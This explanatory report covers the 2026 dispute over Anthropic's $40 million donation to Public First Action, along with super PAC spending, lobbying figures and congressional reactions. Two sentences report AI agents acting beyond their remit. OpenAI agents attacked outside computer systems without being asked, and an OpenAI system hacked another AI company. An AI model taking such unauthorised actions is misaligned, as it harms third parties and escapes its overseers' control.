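# The charge that Anthropic's $40 million in political spending seeks AI rules that favor it over smaller rivals

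## What is the dispute about?

Anthropic, an American company that develops and sells the Claude AI models, gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safety rules and has links to committees backing candidates who want such rules. That September, members of Congress warned that such spending could lead to regulation that entrenches the largest AI developers and drives out smaller ones, while Anthropic says its concern is safety.

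### The charge and the reply

The charge predates the 2026 donations. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held it mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging startups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Critics of the donations make much the same case. They say Anthropic raises alarm about the dangers of AI, then funds a campaign for laws whose testing and auditing requirements a company of its size can meet and a startup cannot. The columnist Erick Erickson argued along these lines in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), which he disclosed that Anthropic's own Claude had written with only a few edits from him. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million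 to AI Regulation Group*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, adds the complaint that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is hypocritical to warn about AI while continuing to improve it.

When it announced the first donation in February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the policies it was paying to promote were not for its own benefit, because "effective AI governance means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It denied trying to hold back smaller or less well-resourced developers, and said that transparency rules, for example, should apply only to companies building the most powerful models. When it made the second donation in July, Anthropic (2026) argued that the case had grown stronger, since its own Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities that an attacker could have exploited. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions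 the accusation of regulatory capture by name and says the company has kept pressing for regulation despite it.

### Anthropic and its "smaller rivals"

Anthropic is a large company. Its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, although its growth slowed and it swung back to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It is preparing to sell shares to the public. Its main competitors are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), which is critical of Amodei, describes Anthropic as currently winning the race among them. Companies that train models among the most capable of their time are called frontier developers. People who worry about smaller rivals don't mean OpenAI or Google, but it is less clear whom they do mean, because the phrase covers companies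 in quite different positions.

Most AI startups don't train large models. A startup might sell a tool that reviews contracts or answers a shop's customers, and pay Anthropic, OpenAI or Google each time the tool uses one of their models. Such a startup is at least as much Anthropic's customer as its rival, though Anthropic also sells finished products, such as the programming tool Claude Code, that compete with those of some customers. A law on how developers train and test frontier models would place no direct duty on the startup, and would affect it only if models became more expensive, came out later, or came from fewer suppliers.

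Mid-sized developers such as Cohere, in Toronto, and Mistral, in Paris, train their own models on far smaller budgets than Anthropic's. The argument about compliance costs is strongest for these companies. A federal rule could bind them, depending on which developers lawmakers chose to cover.

The dispute also concerns makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. These makers can be large or small. Erickson names Meta, for its open models, as the competitor most exposed to the rules Anthropic wants, and in the same column puts Meta's profit last year at over $60 billion. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg among those who fear that concentrated control of AI would empower a few gatekeepers. Once a model's parameters are public, its developer can no longer monitor, restrict or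 recall it, so a rule that depends on such control is hard for any open-weight maker to obey, whatever its size.

The groups also overlap. Mistral publishes the parameters of many of its models, and plenty of startups build on free models instead of paying for Claude. A restriction on open models could therefore hurt a two-person company that no frontier law would cover.

### Capture, thresholds and preemption

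Regulatory capture occurs when an industry or company shapes rules or regulators to serve its own interests. Erickson's example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once regulated American airlines and by his account never approved a new major ("trunk") airline in 40 years. The airlines had captured an agency that already existed. Congress has not yet created an AI regulator, so the charge against Anthropic is mostly about how the rules are written.

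Critics make two different claims, one about the effects of AI rules and one about Anthropic's intent. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) paraphrases critics, including Sacks, as saying that rules meant to improve safety could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. This could be true even of a rule proposed in good faith, since sincere motives do not lower a small company's legal bills. Sacks made the claim about intent in 2025, when he spoke of a "strategy". Showing that a rule would help Anthropic does not establish that Anthropic wants it for that reason.

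A coverage threshold is the level of computing power, revenue or spending above which a rule applies to a developer. Computing power is usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs over the whole training of a model. A law might, for instance, bind only developers that have spent more than 10^26 FLOP on one model and take in more than $500 million a year. Developers below the threshold are exempt, so a startup would want to fall short of it. Erickson's column seems to confuse this kind of threshold with a test that developers must pass when it says that, under an approval process keyed to model size, Anthropic "clears the threshold and startups do not". A coverage threshold becomes a problem for a startup that grows past it, or if lawmakers set it low to begin with.

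Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Several states have passed transparency laws for AI developers, with Anthropic's support. A company that operates nationwide has to keep track of all of them. This burden is behind Sacks's complaint about state regulation, and one national standard would remove it. Anthropic opposes preemption unless Congress first enacts stronger safeguards. Sunil (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* that the company told Congress in June not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks.

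### Why the $40 million is not lobbying

The $40 million is separate from Anthropic's lobbying spending, though accounts of the dispute often describe it as lobbying. In American law, lobbying is paid contact with officials about laws or policy, and companies disclose what they spend on it every quarter. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025, and that its lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. The 2026 figure is less than a tenth of the $40 million.

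An election donation supports candidates, or committees that campaign for them. The best-known such committees are super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Amodei himself gave $1 million to a super PAC that favors AI safeguards, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in July in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*.

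Anthropic's $40 million is much closer to election spending than to lobbying, though it is not exactly election spending. Lobbyists try to persuade people who already hold office, whereas this money is meant to change what voters and candidates care about before anyone takes office. It went to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), which is a tax-exempt nonprofit that may campaign on issues and take part in elections, provided that elections are not its main business. Axios (2026) reported in July that the group had ties to three super PACs, which back candidates across the political spectrum. Those ties explain headlines such as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic, however, says that it gave both donations exclusively for public education and policy work, and that the group cannot use them to influence the election of any candidate,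 so "political donation" is the safest term.

### Timeline, February to November 2026

- February 12: Anthropic announces its first $20 million for Public First Action.
- June: Anthropic publishes its Advanced AI Framework, a proposal for federal rules on the most powerful models.
- July 21: Anthropic announces a second $20 million.
- September 8: Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announces his resignation and accuses the industry of gambling with people's lives.
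- September 12: Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls on AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models.
- September 13: President Trump plays down the need for checks on AI.
- September: Members of Congress warn that Anthropic's political spending could lead to rules that favor large developers.
- October 5: Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, writes to Amodei to object to his "alarmist approach" ahead of the share sale, as Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’*, reports. This is a neighboring complaint and does not concern small competitors.
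- Mid-October: Politico obtains a confidential draft of a bill that Anthropic has been pitching to lawmakers. The angriest response comes from safety advocates, who say that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promises to revise it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.
- November 3: Americans vote in the midterm elections for Congress.

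### Washington in September 2026

Coxon's resignation drew wide attention. His post was viewed 165 million times, according to Erickson's column. Concern about AI had already been building. Over the summer, a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to, and more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a petition for tools to "buy time". Semafor reported at the time that Trump was floating further controls on AI development.

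By September Trump had cooled on the idea. Amodei's essay came out on a Saturday, and Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed with it. The next day, at a golf tournament in Ireland, Trump conceded that some regulation was necessary but named none, and he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". He cited competition with China as his reason, saying "whoever wins with AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Trump and his allies dismissed the companies' concerns as overblown or self-serving, according to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Anthropic was also poorly placed to persuade the administration. In June the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on the company that took its models offline for a time. The military had also labeled it a security risk, which led Anthropic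 to take legal action.

Congress, meanwhile, had passed no law on frontier AI, although POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in that Congress. People who spoke to Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, said only one proposal had a chance of passing before 2027, a draft that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune had not yet introduced. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a ban on superintelligence and a pause in development, and Representative Ro Khanna wanted the government to certify new models. The companies disagreed too. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the most supportive of the bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were skeptical. The skeptics feared that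 the talks would leave the industry to police itself. About seven weeks before the midterms, it was still entirely undecided which developers a federal law would cover.

An executive order signed in June set up a voluntary federal scheme for testing frontier models before release. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, both Democrats, traced its history in an October letter to the administration. 李 summarized the letter in *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策* for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The senators wrote that a May draft would have required a 60-day government evaluation and let officials block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Citing press reports, they said the White House made the scheme voluntary after executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected. They suspected the big AI companies of using their influence to get weaker rules, which is nearly the opposite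 of what Sacks had accused Anthropic of.

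## Where did the $40 million go, and what did rivals spend?

Anthropic announced two donations to Public First Action, of $20 million each, on February 12 and July 21, 2026. Only the July announcement includes the condition that neither donation be used to influence an election. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that a spokesman for the group had described this condition before the second donation. Its absence from the February announcement helps explain why early coverage treated the first $20 million as campaign money, but doesn't show that Anthropic added the condition later, since a donor can attach one without publicizing it.

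### A nonprofit and its three super PACs

Public First Action is a nonprofit, but some reports have made it sound like a super PAC. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026), for example, called "Public First" a super PAC that had received $20 million from Anthropic. The confusion comes from the name of one of the nonprofit's three super PACs, Public First PAC, which supports candidates of both parties. The others are Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) names the nonprofit's co-founders as Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma who now heads it, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah.

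Super PACs report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but Public First Action, a nonprofit, does not have to name its donors. In April, Anthropic was its only publicly known donor, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), because Anthropic had announced the donation itself. When Public First Action gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the nonprofit as the donor, not the people or companies that funded it.

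Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC between April and June, according to FEC filings reported in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Over the same three months, Public First PAC raised about $3.4 million, much of it from Anthropic executives and employees, including $1 million from Amodei personally. It sent $3.3 million on to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which was then spending heavily on one congressional primary in New York, so Amodei's money very probably helped pay for that campaign.

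Anthropic says its money did not fund the transfer, and the sums make this plausible. Public First Action had more than $50 million in hand in April, according to Carson. At most $20 million of that came from Anthropic, which leaves over $30 million from other donors, easily enough to cover the transfer. But if Anthropic pays for a public education campaign that the group would have run anyway, the group can spend what it saves on candidates. How far this happened depends on what Public First Action would have done without Anthropic, which no filing can show.

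Anthropic's $40 million could also indirectly allow the group to spend more on elections, even if none of the money pays for campaigns. Under tax law, elections may not be the main business of a 501(c)(4) group, and many groups take this to mean that they should spend less than half of their budget on them. Each dollar spent on public education therefore leaves room for almost another dollar of election spending. Any large donation for education has the same effect, so the effect is not evidence that Anthropic or the group planned it.

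### Leading the Future's money

The main opponent of Public First Action and its super PACs is Leading the Future, a network that wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. It launched in August 2025, some months before Public First Action. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given it $12.5 million by the end of that year (Bloomberg Government, *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul*, 2026) and $25 million by the election (Stan, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the biggest donors. NOTUS (2026) also lists the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity as donors.

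Leading the Future depends on money from Andreessen and Horowitz, whose firm invests in many startups and so has a reason to want light rules for them, but also from the president of Anthropic's main rival. The spending is therefore not a contest between one large company and a group of small ones.

Estimates of what Leading the Future has raised differ by tens of millions of dollars. The committee told NOTUS that it and its affiliates, including nonprofits, had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but Bloomberg Government found $50.8 million in the FEC filings. By April the network claimed more than $140 million. The super PAC itself had reported another $25 million in the first quarter, bringing the total in its filings to about $76 million. The rest may be pledges or money held by the affiliated nonprofits.

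Public First Action's total is also self-reported. On June 30, the group said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Anthropic had given nothing since February, so that figure excludes its second donation, which would bring the total above $100 million and Anthropic's share to at most 40 percent.

| | Public First Action and its super PACs | Leading the Future and affiliates |
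|---|---|---|
| Largest publicly known donors | Anthropic, $40 million (not for elections) | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each |
| AI company executives | Dario Amodei, $1 million to Public First PAC | Greg Brockman, among the largest donors |
| Total raised, by the group's own account | Over $80 million by June 30 | Over $140 million by mid-April |
| Spent on races by the end of June (CNBC) | $20 million | Over $24 million |

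The two networks were much closer in spending than in fundraising. If other groups are included, the side that favors safety rules had spent more as of late June, nearly $28 million against $22 million. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites these figures from the publication Transformer. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was exaggerating when he told POGO in October that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

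Leading the Future's filings are not fully transparent either. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), The Intercept found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this breaks FEC disclosure rules.

### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

The two networks fought hardest over the Democratic primary to replace Representative Jerry Nadler, who was giving up his Manhattan seat. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former computer engineer who had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law that places safety requirements on frontier AI developers.

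Leading the Future made Bores its top target. CNBC reports that the group opposed him in large part because he had pushed for an earlier, stricter version of the RAISE Act, and that it supports the final law. Before the act became law, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties, which brought it closer to a similar law in California.

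By February 19, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million on television ads and messages attacking Bores. That day, a week after Anthropic announced its first donation, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that Public First Action's Democratic arm was putting $450,000 into the race to support him. Both sides kept adding money until the vote on June 23. Bores complained that the attacks would deter other state lawmakers and members of Congress, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026).

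Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million against Bores. Estimates of spending on the other side vary more. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from FEC records that the two networks together spent $21.3 million on the race, which implies about $13 million from Public First's side. Stan puts Public First's share at about $15 million. Rogelberg's figure of $19 million covers pro-safety super PACs in general, which probably explains most of the difference. By either of the two lower estimates, well over half of the $20 million that Public First's network had spent by the end of June went to this primary.

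Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, by 35.0 percent to 39.1 percent, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* reported that it was the second most expensive House primary on record, by the count of the ad-tracking firm AdImpact. On election night, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them.

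Lasher's phrase and the headlines about a proxy war between Anthropic and OpenAI simplify who paid. Leading the Future's OpenAI-linked money came from Brockman and investors in OpenAI, and Anthropic says its own donation could not be used for elections. But Amodei and some Anthropic employees paid for part of the campaign as individuals.

It is hard to say what the $8 million against Bores achieved. Lasher was the favorite, and a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to support him, as NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reported. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and pledged after winning to pursue the same regulation as Bores, so Leading the Future defeated Bores but still got a winner who supports AI rules. Public First's network spent more and lost, although Bores said afterwards that the spending had raised the profile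 of AI as an issue.

Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, suggested to Rogelberg that both networks were partly sending a message to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted them to see that the industry would go after anyone who pushed for regulation without consulting it, and Public First wanted them to see that they would have support. If he is right, one district's result is a poor measure of whether the money worked. A better measure would be how many legislators later held back from sponsoring an AI bill, or felt safe enough to sponsor one, but campaign finance records don't track that.

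### The other primaries and the November election

Public First's network spent far less on other candidates. By mid-April it had spent about $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and roughly $250,000 supporting Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican. It had also spent heavily on House primaries in Texas. Leading the Future had backed Republicans in Texas and North Carolina, including Chris Gober, whom it supported with $750,000 of advertising.

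According to CNBC's count in early July, Public First had backed candidates in 11 primary races and lost only with Bores, although Axios had called its first-night results mixed. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported, 25 had won, one had lost, and two had not yet faced voters. These records are weak evidence that the money affected the results because, as Kovacevich pointed out, AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who usually win anyway. Foushee and Ricketts, for example, already held their seats.

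Most states had finished their primaries by September, when members of Congress complained about Anthropic. Sledge calculates that the two networks together spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Leading the Future spent at least $24 million of this, so Public First's super PACs spent at most about $27 million. Carson had said in the summer that his group planned to spend in 50 to 60 races by the end of the midterms.

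Both networks then largely avoided close contests. Sledge reports that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and links this to public anger over data centers and the threat AI poses to jobs. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed Graham "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

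AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the whole cycle, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Her *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs had won every race that was never in doubt, but that most of their money in competitive races had backed losing candidates.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", but most Republicans backed by either network lost in the closest races, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Since Republicans lost whichever position on AI their backers held, their party is a more likely explanation than the money or AI. A survey from before the summer, cited by Rogelberg, also ranked AI only 29th in importance among 39 issues, though it had risen faster than any other.

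Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank. Sam Altman had concluded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The cryptocurrency industry's experience is a reason to think it still might. Its super PAC, Fairshake, spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections, and Congress then passed a major law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of a currency. CNBC presents the law as a result of the spending. The timing is consistent with that, but also with Congress having been ready to pass the law anyway.

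### Lobbying in 2026

Anthropic spent more on lobbying than OpenAI and much less than Meta in each of the first two quarters of 2026. The table shows federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars. A dash means the reports cited below give no separate figure.

| Company | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 1.97 | – |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 | – |
| Meta | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 |
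| Google | 2.9 | 3.57 | – |
| Amazon | 4.4 | – | – |
| Microsoft | – | 2.69 | – |

The first-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The second-quarter figures also come from Axios, except Anthropic's, which The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) gives more exactly. Meta's third-quarter total, the highest of any large technology company, comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Companies will report fourth-quarter figures in January 2027.

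POGO puts the combined third-quarter spending of Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, up 23 percent from the second quarter and 61 percent from a year earlier. This implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter. The Next Web reports that Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $3.17 million and that Nvidia spent less than Anthropic's $1.97 million, which adds up to less than $5.2 million. The two evidently counted differently, so POGO's total cannot be used to fill the gaps in the table.

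Anthropic spent $210,000 on lobbying in 2023, the year it began, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Its lobbying has grown quickly since then, but the $40 million for Public First Action is still about twice what Meta, the biggest spender, paid for lobbying in the first nine months of 2026.

Some of the growth has little to do with safety rules. In the first quarter, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, and the subjects it reported included defense procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy". In the second quarter, they included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. Lobbying reports list the subjects a company raised, but not which side it took or what wording it asked for, so they don't show whether Anthropic's lobbyists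 wanted safety standards that spared small developers or covered them.

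## What did members of Congress say?

No member of Congress appears to have said on the record that Anthropic's $40 million would buy rules that hurt smaller developers, though several made parts of that argument. The closest in September 2026 were two Republican senators, Ted Cruz of Texas and Josh Hawley of Missouri, who accused the leading AI companies of wanting a monopoly or permission to collude. But both were objecting to an antitrust exemption, and neither mentioned Anthropic or its donations in the remarks Politico published.

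### Cruz and Hawley on September 15

Amodei had published his essay on slowing AI development three days earlier, and Altman and Musk had agreed with it. Competitors that agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law. AI companies therefore approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Cruz chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles much of the Senate's AI legislation, but he made his remarks at a Judiciary Committee hearing with the FBI director, Kash Patel. He mocked AI chief executives for warning that they were about to destroy the world and then, in his telling, demanding "give us control of the government so we can lock in our monopoly status". He said their aim was to keep innovators from challenging them. He called this "just lunacy" and said anyone about to destroy the world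 should stop. Mark (2026), *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*, reposts Politico's report of the remarks.

Cruz was parodying Amodei, Altman and Musk, who had asked for more government oversight, as ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes. Oversight would give them control of the government only if they could shape the rules or the regulator, so the joke depends on the assumption that regulatory capture would succeed.

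Hawley, who chairs the Judiciary subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, rejected the exemption. "Absolutely not," he said, adding that he would never agree to exempt "a small group of three or four" of the most powerful companies in history so that they could "collude together". Companies that coordinate can keep prices up or hold back products whether or not Congress passes an AI law, so this objection doesn't depend on safety rules. Hawley had already raised this concern in February 2025, a year before Anthropic's first donation, when he told President Trump's nominee to run the Justice Department's antitrust division that he was worried about "monopoly power in AI", according to his office's *Hawley Questions Trump DOJ Antitrust Nominee on Antitrust Enforcement* (2025).

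The Trump administration sided with the two senators. It called the companies' request "moat-digging", after the business term for a barrier that keeps competitors out. Others in the Senate had been more receptive. Two days after the hearing, Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had earlier that year secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense policy bill.

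### Who made which claim

The charge against Anthropic combines several claims, and different people made them at different times.

| Claim | Who made it | Did they name Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies have too much influence over policy | Cruz (July 2024); Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal (October 2026) | Cruz did not; Warren and Blumenthal named it among several companies |
| Regulation would protect large companies from smaller ones | Cruz (July 2024, September 2026); David Sacks (October 2025) | Only Sacks |
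| Talk of danger serves a commercial aim | Cruz (July 2024, September 2026); Sacks (October 2025) | Only Sacks |
| Large AI companies want legal permission to coordinate | Hawley (September 2026) | No |

Sacks came closest to making the full charge, but he worked in the White House, not Congress, and made his accusation four months before the first donation.

Cruz complained about companies seeking influence by placing former employees in government, while Warren and Blumenthal complained about executives objecting privately to draft rules. Neither complaint involves donations to political groups. To apply either one to the $40 million, a critic would have to show that Public First Action's campaigns are likely to change who writes AI law or what they think, and that the resulting law would suit Anthropic better than its smaller competitors. Public First Action's stated goals and choice of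 candidates are relevant to the first point, and the second depends on the text of the rules.

### Cruz's argument in 2024

Cruz had set out his reasoning more fully in late July 2024. Democrats then controlled the Senate, he was the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, and the committee was about to consider a group of AI bills. Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI* gives his prepared remarks. He described a sequence of events:

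1. Wealthy AI entrepreneurs and their corporate allies exaggerate how powerful and dangerous their products are, and say they need the government to save them from themselves.
2. Their companies place former employees in the executive branch and Congress, where these people write frameworks and bills on "responsible" AI.
3. The companies applaud when lawmakers create a new bureaucracy to control the technology.

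Cruz called this "a tale as old as time: regulatory capture". He predicted that Congress would end up shielding "large, powerful, incumbent companies from competition" while innovation moved to China. He did not name a company or explain which requirements a small developer could not meet. He also expected the biggest gains to go to consultants and contractors, who would presumably be paid to help companies comply. If he was right, large developers would pay them too, but could afford it more easily.

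Cruz's argument relied partly on his claim in 2024 that the existential dangers of AI were "all theoretical" and that nobody had seen such damage. That claim was harder to make by September 2026, when OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems and Hawley had opened an investigation into the company over its system's hacking of another AI company. These incidents don't refute the charge of capture, because they fall far short of human extinction and a company can profit from warning about a real danger. But they make it harder to infer that the warnings are insincere because nothing has gone wrong. Cruz seems to have changed his position somewhat, as he told the Senate later in September 2026 that he shared concerns about AI safety.

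Cruz made this argument about 18 months before Anthropic gave Public First Action any money, so he can't have invented it to attack the donations. For the same reason, his repeating it in September 2026 is not evidence that the donations had bought anything.

His prediction about China is also open to dispute. Cruz and former Senator Phil Gramm made a related case for deregulation in a 2024 op-ed. Lawfare responds that some effective policies for competing with China add rules. For example, Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, has proposed requiring location tracking in advanced AI chips so that officials can enforce export controls. Lawfare also suggests that direct constraints on AI companies might increase public trust and so speed up adoption.

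### Sacks's accusation in 2025

Sacks took Cruz's complaint about an industry and applied it to one company. He also directed it at state laws, whereas Cruz's 2024 remarks had been about a federal bureaucracy. Cruz and the White House both wanted a federal law to override the state laws.

The two men therefore had a policy reason to make the charge. If Anthropic was behind the state laws and wanted them for commercial reasons, Congress would have less reason to respect those laws. The accusation could still be true, but the critics' motives deserve the same scrutiny as Anthropic's, and the effects of a particular rule are a better guide than what either side says about the other.

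### What Cruz and Hawley wanted instead

Cruz and Hawley agreed about antitrust exemptions but disagreed about regulation. In September 2025 Cruz proposed the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for two-year exemptions from federal regulations. Claims Journal (2025) reports that applicants would have to describe the safety and financial risks and how they would limit them, and quotes Cruz as saying that "a regulatory sandbox is not a free pass". The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of the bill, points out that a company could renew its exemption four times, for a total of ten years.

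Cruz's worry about small companies also applies, to some extent, to his own bill. Writing a convincing application for an exemption takes lawyers and engineers, and Google and Anthropic have far more of them than a startup does. But a startup that won an exemption would save money, while a testing requirement can only cost it money.

By September 2026 Cruz was also working with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on a bill about catastrophic risks from AI. OpenAI supported their talks and Anthropic was skeptical of them, so if any leading developer was close to getting the federal law it wanted that month, it was probably OpenAI.

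Hawley wanted stricter rules. He had opposed Cruz's attempts to add a moratorium on state AI regulation to spending bills (Axios, *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy*, 2026). In a June 2026 op-ed, *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, he discussed what the federal government should do about jobs, data centers and safety. On September 15, the day he rejected the antitrust exemption, he and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Two weeks later, he argued in The Washington Post that frontier models should have to be tested before release.

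Hawley can therefore believe, without contradiction, that the largest AI companies want a monopoly and still support the kind of safety rule that critics say would give them one. If testing were mandatory and there were no antitrust exemption, the big developers would bear the cost of the tests and still have to compete with one another. Smaller developers would be worse off only if the testing covered them too, or if they had to meet its standards to win customers.

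### Republicans who preferred self-regulation

The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said on September 15 that the industry's warnings that AI could wipe out humanity were overstated. He said AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that he opposed a moratorium on development because the United States would lose its edge over China. Two days earlier, he told CNN that he wanted a "partnership" with AI companies, according to Gold and Wu.

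Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican from North Carolina, rejected Trump's description of the AI danger as a "hoax". But he too wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, some of which Congress could then write into law.

Self-regulation avoids creating a regulator that companies could capture, but it lets them write the rules themselves. Whether that helps small developers depends on whether the large companies' rules stay voluntary. If Congress codified standards that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed on among themselves, as Tillis's plan would allow, smaller companies would have to follow rules they had no part in writing. Someone who fears capture therefore has as much reason to worry about Tillis's plan as about one from Anthropic.

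### Members who defended safety rules

Senators were calling for AI rules by September 10, two days after Coxon announced his resignation, as Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reported. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the coming recess until Congress passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Roll Call's reports that month describe five main proposals:

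| Sponsors or negotiators | What the proposal would do |
|---|---|
| Senators Mark Warner and Brian Schatz (both Democrats) | Create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with enforceable standards; give it access to frontier models at least 45 days before release |
| Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks; override state laws on AI development for three years |
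| Senators Hawley (Republican) and Blumenthal (Democrat) | Set up an Energy Department program to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control |
| Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Require a "kill switch" in powerful frontier models; let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns |
| Senators Thune and Cruz (Republicans) and Klobuchar (Democrat) | Address catastrophic risks; the text was still unpublished in mid-September |

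The sponsors mostly said their bills were aimed at frontier or advanced models, so few seem to have had startups in mind. Whether a bill applied to a particular developer would depend on how it defined those terms.

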